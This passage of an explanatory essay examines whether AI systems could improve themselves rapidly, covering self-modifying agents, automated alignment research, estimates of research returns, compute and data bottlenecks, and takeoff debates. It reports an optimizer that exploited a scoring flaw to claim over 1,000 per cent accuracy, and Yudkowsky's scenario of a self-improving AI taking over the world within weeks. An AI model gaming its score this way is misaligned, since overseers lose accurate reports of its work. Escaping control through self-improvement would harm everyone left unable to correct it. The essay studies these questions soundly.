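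With GPT-4 as the model, average performance on fresh examples rose over one to three rounds. GPT-4 rebuilt the improver around search methods such as keeping several of the best versions and developing each further. One rebuilt improver also beat the original on five tasks it had never practised. It scored 75 per cent on a type of logic puzzle, compared with 21 per cent for the original, but only 22.1 per cent compared with 20.6 on a problem of assigning facilities to sites.

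With weaker models, the same loop made performance worse. GPT-3.5's performance fell on average, and only three of its 25 runs gained 3 per cent or more. Its ideas were often reasonable, but it carried them out badly, and the damage made the improver less able to repair itself. This agrees with Yudkowsky's prediction that a system too weak to make useful changes would stall. The results fit the other half of his prediction less well, because GPT-4 was strong enough to make useful changes but did not break through. But he was thinking of a system that could rewrite all of itself, and GPT-4 could not change its own network.

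The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues built two years later, modifies a coding agent, a language model with software that lets it run commands and edit files. The first agent had two simple tools. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive of all working versions so far, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent examined the logs of its own test results, proposed a feature and wrote it into its own code. If the new version could still edit code, it joined the archive.

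In a run of about two weeks, the best agent's success rate rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs from public software projects. In a separate run, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages. The agents had given themselves finer editing tools and had learned to attempt a problem several times and pick the best attempt. These changes also helped when Zhang and colleagues swapped in a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With that model, the original agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench problems in the test, and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent.

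Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes, so the products improved but the designer didn't. Its gains soon tapered off. This result bears directly on Good's argument, because it is small-scale evidence that a better designer keeps finding improvements after a fixed one has run out.

This result is weaker evidence for an explosion than it may sound. Zhang and colleagues deliberately started with a simple agent, and the best evolved one roughly matched the best open-source agent that people had designed for SWE-bench but remained behind the best proprietary ones. Most of the run's progress was progress human engineers had already made. The paper leaves open whether a longer run would have kept improving the agent.

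A third system, AlphaEvolve (2025), doesn't modify itself. The user supplies a description of a problem, a first program that solves it badly, and an evaluator, which is another program that scores solutions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how language models "mutate" the better programs in a growing population, and the evaluator's scores determine which are kept. AlphaEvolve is relevant to self-improvement because of what people have used it for. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design, and kernels for matrix multiplication, the small programs that do most of the arithmetic when a model trains. If a person installs a faster kernel, the next model is cheaper to train.

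| System | What it changed | What people kept fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer | The improver's code | The language model, the practice task, the scoring |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools and way of working | The language models, the coding tests, the rules for running the archive and choosing which agent to modify |
| AlphaEvolve | A program the user submits | The problem, the evaluator, AlphaEvolve itself |

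Later systems have made some items in the right-hand column editable. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent together with its descendants, because an agent that scores well may not be good at producing better agents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

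The fixed model is the most serious restriction, because a better scaffold only makes fuller use of the ability a model already has. Zhang and colleagues say that an agent could in principle rewrite the scripts that train its model, but they left this for later because of the computing it would need. Yet most of the progress has come from new models. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, models went from solving a few per cent of SWE-bench to nearly all of it in two years.

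A search guided by a fixed score finds whatever raises that score, whether or not it is what people wanted. In an early version of the Self-Taught Optimizer, a flaw in the scoring formula let a program reach over 1,000 per cent accuracy by returning its answers in an unexpected shape, and a person had to notice that the result was impossible. Devising a sound score also takes work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would guide it towards valid solutions.

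### Research that comes with a score

AI companies have begun to give their models the work that these systems left out, including the training of other models. Anthropic gives each new model it releases the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

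Anthropic warns against taking 52 as the speed-up of a real training run, since the figure depends on how inefficient the starting code is. The comparison between models is more reliable because they all started from the same code. It shows a very large gain in eleven months at the single task of trying changes to a program and keeping those that make it faster.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a harder test, in which AI agents had to devise new training methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten ways models misbehave, such as lying under pressure or flattering the user, and set agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to train each fault out of a small open model. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel, for up to 48 hours each. An agent would study earlier work and the other agents' results, write up a method, train the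 small model for about half an hour on one chip, and get back a score from a separate program.

The methods worked on all ten faults, including on a test the agents had never seen, and they also worked on larger models. Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers experienced in the field to propose methods for the same tests, and received ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the untreated model and a perfect score, while the human ideas closed 20 per cent.

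That comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, while people supplied 30 ideas for seven faults, or about four per fault. The result does show that agents can now run the whole cycle of proposing, training and measuring without human intervention.

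It also offers some evidence in the dispute between Kirk-Giannini and his critic over whether copies of one researcher would share blind spots. On flattery, the copies did think alike, with 98 per cent of their methods using one approach from a well-known paper. But across the ten faults, trying a wider range of ideas was not associated with better scores, so the sameness seems to have done little harm on these tasks.

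In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours it tried over 50 sets of training data and raised the model's score on a behavioural audit to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. An AI system had changed the network of a stronger one, which is closer to Good's picture than anything a scaffold can do. But it improved the stronger model's behaviour, not its intelligence, and people had built that model, written the audit and limited Sonnet 5 to supplying data.

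A program can score the results of all these tasks, which makes them much easier to automate. Suppose that only one proposal in a hundred is any good. An agent that makes 300 proposals has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one good one, and an accurate score will identify it. The agent doesn't need to know beforehand which ideas are promising, because it can easily test them all. Developers can also train models on the score, as Salvaggio observed.

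People still exercised judgement, but earlier, when they decided what to measure. Chen and colleagues inspected every test's examples and scoring by hand before admitting it. They also found that agents did no better when they started from a researcher's idea, and suggest that current agents may not need such guidance. That is plausible for faults that already have good tests, because people have done much of the thinking in advance.

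### Research without one

Most research questions have no built-in score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, ran the experiment on which Salvaggio based his doubts about the "self" in self-improvement. In their "shadow evaluation", an agent works on the research question of an unpublished paper, and that paper's authors grade the result.

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The research question in the first was how the "personas" that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. In the second, it was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables has drifted from the kind it can handle. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credits, further credits for chips, and access to the open web.

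The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to step in for only one software fault. Nine of the eleven collaborators who had predicted how the agents would fail wrongly expected them to get stuck in errors they could not fix.

The agents' first ideas were quite good, although people often say that AI systems lack research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. The human authors found the ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The problems began when the agents tested them. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other considered six approaches, gave up on all of them within fourteen hours, and spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that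 no approach of that kind could work. One grader called this inference "a huge leap".

In both runs the agent began with its most ambitious idea, tried it on a small or artificial set of data, found no effect, and moved on to something duller. This can mean abandoning a good idea on weak evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that an idea has a 20 per cent chance of being right, and that a quick test would detect a real effect only 30 per cent of the time and report a false one 5 per cent of the time. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the idea is right falls only to about 16 per cent, so the researcher has learned very little and should run a better test. If the test would have detected a real effect 90 per cent of the time, the chance falls below 3 per cent, and it is sensible to move on. A researcher deciding whether to drop an idea therefore has to judge the test as well as its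 result, and the agents had no automatic score for the quality of their tests.

The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, but the feedback didn't solve their problems. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, although both finished with more than half of their model credits unspent.

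Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading work written by an AI. Kirgis and colleagues add that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They also required the agents to submit a paper, which may have encouraged the agent that found nothing to present that as a discovery. No human researcher was given the same task. The original researchers worked for months and used far more computing, so a good scientist with six days and the agents' budget might also have failed. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left resources unused and that the graders objected mainly to the choice of experiments rather than their small number. That is a fair answer, though a human comparison would have been better. When they repeated one question with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, it used up its credits in just over two days and made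 most of the same mistakes.

Anthropic has tried to measure this kind of judgement on a smaller scale. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the model's answer with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64 per cent. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. The trend is encouraging for anyone who hopes to automate research, but the test covers only single steps in projects that people had already chosen.

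### Automating one task after another

A company can hand part of this work to AI agents before any system can do all of it. If the agents can do the engineering but misjudge their own experiments, people can judge the experiments. Anthropic describes its own history this way. Staff first used chatbots to write short pieces of code, then agents that edited whole files, and now use agents that work for hours and delegate to other agents. People handed over more of the work as the models became able to do it, and those models helped build successors that were better at the next part, though no model became able to improve itself at any point.

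This account does not require a seed AI, a first system that improves itself, so it avoids the old objection that nobody has explained how such a system would come to exist. Tadepalli's model, which does not require full automation, gives the idea some formal support.

Anthropic goes further and argues that research judgement may matter less than people think. It says that ideas that change the field arrive years apart, and that in between, researchers make a system bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. According to Anthropic, models already do much of this well, and each person could direct far more work even if Claude never acquires good research judgement. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but its description of everyday AI research is believable, and Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research.

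The tasks left to people then limit the pace, like the part of the computer program in Thorstad's example that could not be shortened. If a project's steps must be done in sequence, automating 90 per cent of the work can speed it up at most tenfold, and automating 99 per cent at most a hundredfold, so the last few tasks matter most. Anthropic has already met a mild form of this problem. Once models were writing most of its code, human review became the bottleneck.

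So gradual automation removes the leap at the beginning of the story, but something like a leap remains at the end. The remaining tasks are the ones that the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues did badly, such as noticing that a test was too weak or that a project needed to start again. It is much better to have the difficulty there, because researchers can set these tasks, grade the results, and check with each new generation of models whether the gap is closing.

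It might close in two obvious ways. One is to find a way to score judgement. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts to train better AI researchers, much as they now use automatic checks to train better AI programmers. Kirgis and colleagues suggest this but could not test it. Both of their agents' papers were poor, so reviewers that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate as reviewers that recognised quality.

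The other way is to try every idea instead of judging which ones are worth trying. This is practical only when each trial takes little computing. Chen and colleagues' agents could test hundreds of methods because each test took half an hour on one chip. A training run on 5,000 chips for thirty days uses as much computing as about seven million of those tests, and no company can run hundreds of them to find the best method. Researchers therefore try ideas on small models first, but the results don't always carry over to large ones. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that a team of Claude agents had recovered 97 per cent of the possible gain when using a weaker model to train a stronger one, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers. The method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, so somebody still had to decide whether it was worth a large run.

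## Whether improvements get harder faster than researchers multiply

In the simple workforce model, if AI systems take over all of this research, the loop speeds up by itself only when the returns parameter, r, is above 1. Researchers disagree about whether it is. Some critics think r hardly matters, because a shortage of chips or data would stop the loop anyway.

### Estimating r from past research

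The usual way to estimate r is to divide the technology's growth rate by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. If the technology doubles five times while research effort doubles once, r is 5. Cunningham and colleagues show that this method is exact when the technology improves at a constant rate, and roughly right when the rate is nearly constant.

Nicholas Bloom and three other economists studied industries from farming to semiconductors in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Thorstad took his figure for the eighteenfold fall in the productivity of chip research from this paper. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort on chips doubled about four times and chip capacity doubled about twenty-one times, so r is about 5. This case is unusually well documented because engineers counted transistors for decades, but AI software may not resemble it.

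Two studies come closer to AI. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024) estimated how research effort had turned into progress in software, and Eth and Davidson did the same for AI algorithms in Forethought's paper on the software loop. According to Cunningham and colleagues, both studies imply that a research staff of fixed size would make slower and slower progress. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas have since found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

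Those findings don't show that r is below 1, because an automated company's research staff would not stay fixed. Dwarkesh Patel doubts that the human record is a good guide. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI systems have recently made many discoveries through sheer persistence, and that they could find many easy improvements that people have missed.

Estimating r for AI directly requires the growth rates of research effort and algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research effort is growing about threefold a year, because staff at leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. The published estimates they collect for algorithmic efficiency vary much more, and the resulting estimates of r vary with them.

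| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | r, if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3 times | Pretraining in general | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | All training methods together | 1.1 |
| 10 times | All training methods together, a newer estimate | 2.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues use the threefold estimate, which makes r exactly 1, the break-even value in the middle of the table. A reader who preferred the first or last row would expect a very different future.

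The estimates vary partly because nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly. Researchers usually estimate how much of a model's improvement came from extra training compute and attribute the rest to algorithms. Errors in the compute figures therefore distort the estimates of algorithmic progress, and since 2024 companies have published little about the compute used to train their models.

Research effort is also hard to count. Company headcounts include people who do no research. If actual research effort had only doubled each year, the threefold estimate would give an r of 1.6. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding within the company had grown 100-fold in six months. If that work counts as research, effort has lately grown much faster than threefold a year, and r is lower than in the table unless progress has sped up to match.

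### Whether copies add up like people

All these estimates describe research done mainly by humans. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam doubts that copies of an AI model would add as much as human researchers do.

Naam points out that models of an explosion make strong assumptions about how much extra researchers speed up progress. In Forethought's illustrative version, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Chan and colleagues go further and assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. Naam reviews experiments with teams of AI agents and finds that the returns look logarithmic at best, so each doubling of the team adds at most a fixed amount.

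In the earlier example, each doubling of efficiency also doubled the number of the company's AI researchers, but took one and a half times as much research as the last. The doublings took 12, 9 and just under 7 months, because twice as many researchers did twice as much research. With logarithmic returns, as the workforce grows from 1 to 2, 4 and 8 units, its output grows only from 1 to 2, 3 and 4. Successive doublings then take about 12, 9, 9, 10, 12 and 15 months, so the loop speeds up briefly and then slows down permanently.

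But Naam's experiments test whether a bigger team can solve a harder problem. He agrees that more agents can solve many separate problems faster. AI research includes both kinds of work. A thousand agents can test a thousand small changes to a training program at once, but they may be no more likely than ten agents to think of a new kind of network. OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents at once when its system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, but as Naam says, we can't tell from that number alone what the additional agents contributed.

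### Measuring the strength of the loop

An r above 1 is enough for acceleration only if doubling efficiency doubles the research effort. Cunningham and colleagues drop that assumption and measure each link in the loop separately.

They describe each link by its elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. Suppose a 1 per cent gain in efficiency makes models 0.5 per cent more capable, and models that are 1 per cent more capable find improvements 0.8 per cent faster. Multiplying the two elasticities gives 0.4 for the whole loop. Suppose also that existing discoveries directly help researchers find new ones, forming a second loop with an elasticity of 0.3. Adding the two loops gives 0.7, below the 1 needed for acceleration, so growth slows.

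To put real numbers into the condition, they rewrite it as three factors whose product must exceed 1. The first is r, which they set at 1. The second is how much research effort rises when AI models become more capable, and the third is how much more capable the models become when algorithms improve. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research institute Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks.

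The third factor comes from past models. On average, doubling the computing used for training has raised a model's ECI by about 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. With r at 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before, so the loop sustains itself if a gain of 4.5 points roughly doubles the company's research effort, which is about 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

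They estimate the actual gain by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies from that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold. Reaching 15 per cent would have required a more than ninefold gain.

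Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, since it comes from people estimating their own productivity. Research also needs chips, so making people four times as fast does not multiply research effort by four. Both points imply that the true gain is below 9 per cent.

The loop may also be closer to the threshold than it looks. The 9 per cent is an average over a period in which the models changed greatly. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent rate would be 19 per cent per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the rate has been rising, because better models help with more of the work. The threshold also depends on r. If efficiency is growing tenfold a year, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent average.

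Their conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger is therefore a reasonable best guess, but not a secure one. They call their calculation "back-of-the-envelope".

Progress might also fall back below the threshold after passing it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training much more than others. If two processes each take half of a training run's computing and AI can improve only one, even eliminating that one's computing would only halve the total. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If the code for a calculation already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. Progress might come in spurts, each ending when AI has used up the gains in the parts it is good at.

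### Why Naam finds a weaker loop

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, draws on the same model but estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong as it is now to sustain itself. On the figures that Cunningham and colleagues use, less than a doubling would be enough.

The most likely source of the gap is the second factor, how much extra research a more capable model brings. Cunningham and colleagues offer another way to estimate this, using company spending. If a company spends efficiently, an input's share of the budget indicates how much the output depends on it. So if a tenth of the research budget pays for running AI researchers, 10 per cent more AI labour adds about 1 per cent to the total research effort. An older study of the trade-off between better models and more copies implies that one ECI point is worth roughly 15 to 30 per cent more AI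 labour. One point would then add 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort, which is five to ten times too little and matches Naam's range.

The table compares the methods, with r at 1 throughout.

| Basis for the estimate | Gain in research effort per ECI point | How many times stronger the loop must become |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff report a fourfold gain over 16 points | 9% | 1.8 |
| The same calculation with a twofold gain | 4% | 3.6 |
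| The same calculation with a 1.4-fold gain | 2% | 7 |
| A tenth of the budget on AI labour, one point worth 30% more of it | 3% | 5 |
| A tenth of the budget on AI labour, one point worth 15% more of it | 1.5% | 10 |

The middle rows use the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that the gain for individual Anthropic researchers is plausibly more than twofold, because the company reported that each contributor now merges eight times as much code per day as before AI.

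Naam also has a second reason to think the gain is small. He reports that OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. A 1.6-fold gain over 16 ECI points would again put the loop about five times below the threshold. But the number of experiments is an imperfect measure of research, because a team that used AI to choose better experiments could learn more without running many more.

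The weakness of the budget method is that no company has published what share of its research spending goes on running AI, so a tenth is only an example. If the share were half and one ECI point were worth 30 per cent more labour, the loop would just about reach the threshold. OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that the share is rising quickly. The estimate of what a point is worth also combines two studies that used different tasks and generations of models. It is probably too low if, as Tadepalli argues, better models can do research that no number of weaker ones could.

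Naam agrees with Cunningham and colleagues that the loop is below the threshold, but they differ over a number that nobody has measured. Self-reports are the weakest evidence in the table, so a shortfall by a factor of about three to seven is easier to defend than one by a factor of less than two. But the loop's current strength matters less than its trend. A loop that is five times too weak and doubles in strength every year would cross the threshold in a little over two years, while one whose strength has levelled off would never cross it.

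### When researchers need chips

AI researchers may multiply much faster than the chips they need for experiments. How much this matters depends on whether researchers and chips are substitutes, meaning more of one can make up for less of the other, or complements, meaning each is of little use without the other.

Suppose a company has 100 researchers and 100 units of computing for experiments, which together produce 100 units of research a year. Both inputs matter equally at the start. AI then multiplies the researchers while the computing stays fixed. How much research the company then produces depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how much a company changes its mix of two inputs when their relative price changes. A value of 0 means the company always needs the two inputs in the same proportion. Inputs are complements if the value is below 1 and substitutes if it is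 above 1.

| Researchers | Research at an elasticity of 0 | At 0.5 | At 1 | At 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 182 | 316 | 433 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 198 | 1,000 | 3,025 |

Research output has a ceiling at any value below 1. At 0.5, the company can never produce more than 200 units of research, even with a billion AI researchers. At 1 or above, output can grow without limit, though each extra researcher adds less than the last.

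Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using figures on staff and computing at four AI companies. They examined how the companies' mix of the two changed as the price of computing changed relative to salaries. When they treated all research computing alike, researchers and computing came out as substitutes. When they assumed instead that useful experiments must be close in size to the newest models, and so need more computing every year, the two came out as strong complements, with an elasticity of about zero.

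The first result removes the ceiling, and the second implies that a software explosion could stop almost as soon as it began. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which seems right, because the data cover few companies and cannot show which assumption is correct. Still, the two analyses show that the disagreement is about whether researchers can learn what they need from small, cheap experiments or have to keep testing at the size of the latest model.

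According to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and experiments took the rest. The estimate shows how much computing the company chose to use for experiments, but not how many of them had to be large or how the company would have managed with less.

### Progress that depended on bigger training runs

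A shortage of computing power could also weaken the improvements. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Hans Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that better algorithms had helped large models much more than small ones. This is partly because the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, gains more from extra computing power than the design it replaced.

By their estimates, algorithmic efficiency in pretraining grew about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of the largest models. Over eight years, those rates compound to gains of 26-fold and 1,500-fold. Much of the apparent progress in methods was available only to companies that kept increasing the computing power they used for training.

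Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with a deliberately extreme model, in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the computing power used for training. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power. Improving its algorithms from 10 to 100 makes its models ten times as capable. Improving them from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more computing power, even if millions of AI researchers keep finding better algorithms.

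Reality is surely somewhere between this model and the usual one, in which an algorithm is equally useful at every scale. Gundlach's results are strong evidence against the usual model, and so against estimating r from past progress and applying it to a company whose computing power has stopped growing. They don't show that progress would stop, since efficiency improved even at small scale. But if r depends on growing computing power, estimates based on the past twenty years will be too high for a loop that runs on fixed chips, which is the kind that could cycle fastest.

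### Whether data would run out

The evidence on data is just as divided. Beren Millidge has argued that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, including better filtering of pretraining text and the use of costly examples and tasks in later training. If so, AI researchers would need a steady supply of new training material. Ho and his co-authors argue nearly the opposite, that most algorithmic improvements let a model get more out of the data it already has.

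AI can make some of its own data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives the example of mathematics, where a model can write many problems and keep those whose solutions pass a check. Companies also build virtual environments that, like video games, reward a model for doing well. AlphaZero, an earlier system, mastered chess in four hours by practising this way.

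These methods work best when a program can score the answers, so a shortage of data is unlikely to stop AI from getting better at coding. It is more likely to affect the parts of research where results can't be scored automatically. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could help design better training environments, whereas filtering pretraining text seems to help only once.

### Ways round a shortage

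The simplest answer to a shortage of computing is to run smaller experiments. Chen and colleagues' agents tested each new training method in half an hour on one chip. Better algorithms also help, because halving the computing needed to train a test model lets a company train two. This works only if the test models can stay the same size. If they have to grow with the newest models, the bigger experiments use up the computing saved, as in Whitfill and Wu's second analysis.

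Another answer is to choose experiments better. If only one experiment in ten teaches researchers something useful, a system that picked twice as well would double the rate of discovery on the same chips. Perfect choice could raise the rate at most tenfold, which would still be a large gain. But choosing well requires the judgement that the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study lacked. Better choice may well ease the bottleneck once AI systems are good researchers, but it can't be counted on to help them become good researchers in the first place.

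The third answer is to buy more computing. More capable models earn more money, which pays for the chips and data to make the next models more capable. Cunningham and colleagues add these economic loops to the software loop. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported implies a software loop strength of a little under 0.6, where 1 is the threshold. In their equation, training spending could supply the rest if each additional ECI point raised the money available for training by about 7 per cent.

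That is a much easier condition to meet, though it is hard to say how much of a company's budget depends on better models, since investors provide much of the money before customers do. The extra computing also faces outside limits, because companies need power, sites and chip factories. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects. Spending on computing cannot grow faster than the economy for ever. The economic loops therefore make lasting acceleration more plausible but a very fast explosion less so.

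### What would settle it

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, attribute the disagreement among experts mainly to a lack of strong evidence. More studies of past progress are unlikely to provide it, because staff and chips increased as algorithms improved, so it is hard to tell which caused what. METR found no clear bottleneck when it examined Anthropic in late 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks from the public report.

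An AI company could test this directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing for experiments, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. They note that varying the amount of AI labour would be cheaper than varying the number of people. If doubling the AI labour on fixed chips produced nearly as much extra progress as doubling both, computing would not be much of a bottleneck. If it produced almost no extra progress, the software loop could not run for long on existing chips. A cheaper but weaker test is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

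A second trial would measure how much a better model adds, which Naam disputes with Cunningham and colleagues. A company could give some teams its newest model and others an older one. A 15 per cent difference between neighbouring models would be hard to detect. If the two models were five ECI points apart, however, the teams with the newer one would have to get about twice as much done for the loop to reach the threshold with r at 1. The company would have to count improvements that still worked in a large training run, because lines of code and self-reported gains can rise much faster than discoveries. Repeating the trial with each new generation of models would show whether the gain per point was still growing.

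## How sudden the rise could be

People who argue over how suddenly AI could surpass us often mean different things by "sudden". AI's ability might jump at a threshold, so that the first system able to do real research comes straight after one that was hardly any use. It might climb without a jump from human level to far beyond it in a short time, such as a few months. Or it might follow a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, a singularity in the mathematical sense.

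Each of these can happen without the others. Ability that doubled every month would rise about 4,000-fold in a year without ever jumping. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares smooth but rapid progress to Mount Everest, which is steep even though its height changes only slightly from one millimetre to the next. A system might jump past human level and then improve slowly for decades. If the first doubling took thirty years and each later one took half as long as the one before, the curve would reach infinity, but only after sixty years.

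The usual vocabulary adds to the confusion. Researchers call the rise a takeoff, and many call a smooth one "slow". *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that readers will take "slow" to mean powerful AI is a long way off. A smooth takeoff could well bring it sooner, because weaker systems would already have been speeding up AI development. The post suggests "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

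### One inventor or many

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued at length on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether a single AI could leave everyone else behind, an event they called "foom". According to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a reference page on LessWrong, they debated it again in person in June 2011, and Hanson returned to it in 2014. The posts by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues later became a 730-page e-book.

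Yudkowsky thought one project might find the last few insights it needed and build an AI that was better than people at building AI. That system would improve itself and, within perhaps weeks or even hours, become clever enough to take over the world, leaving other projects no time to catch up.

Hanson expected progress to come from many inventors who each added a little and bought or copied one another's work. In his opening posts he imagined a company called UberTool that used its own tools to make better tools, and asked whether investors should believe it could outgrow everyone else. He compared UberTool with the team of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. Engelbart had hoped that better computer tools would help people build still better ones. His team never took over the world, although its tools changed it.

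Hanson also expected the change to be fast. He thought the first human-level AIs would be software copies of human brains, which their owners could duplicate cheaply, and in his model the world economy then doubled every few months. Both men therefore expected a rise that most people would call sudden, but they disagreed about whether one system would rise alone.

Large language models fit neither prediction well. Nobody has copied a human brain into software, and one general training method has produced systems that can write, program and do mathematics. This result is closer to Yudkowsky's few powerful ideas than to Hanson's copied brains, and Yudkowsky said in 2021 that events had gone even further in his direction than he had argued. But the method needed enormous amounts of data, chips and engineering, and several companies have used it to build models of similar ability. As Hanson expected,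 no project has so far moved far ahead of the others.

A faster loop could change that without any secret insight. Suppose two companies each double their algorithmic efficiency every six months, and one is six months ahead, so its systems are twice as efficient. The leader then automates its research and starts to double efficiency every month. Six months later, the rival reaches the level at which the leader sped up, but the leader is now 64 times as efficient. If the rival could copy each discovery within a month, the leader would be only twice as efficient. Ord warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a lead of a few months matters more when more happens in each month. Hanson's view therefore depends on how quickly discoveries leak, and a company that expected an explosion would have a strong reason to keep them secret.

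### A slightly worse version first

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano later took over as the main defender of gradual progress. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) starts from the observation that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. Somebody will therefore probably build a very intelligent AI before anybody builds an incredibly intelligent one. The first system would already transform the world, so its successor would arrive after growth and military power had changed radically.

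Part of Christiano's argument rests on investors' incentives. Suppose a company could raise enough money to train an AI able to take over the world. Six months earlier, someone could have raised half as much to train an AI that merely transformed the world, and then collected six months of enormous profits. Investors looking for such opportunities should fill any gap in capability before it grows large. Christiano applies the same reasoning to self-improvement, and expects an AI that is mediocre at it to come before one that is great at it.

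Christiano also made a testable prediction, that world output will complete a doubling in four years before it first doubles in one. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, whereas at 3 per cent a year the economy takes about 23 years to double. He guessed that AI able to produce growth of 50 per cent a year would arrive years, rather than months or decades, before AI able to produce 100 per cent. He was not very confident in this supposedly slow view, and according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

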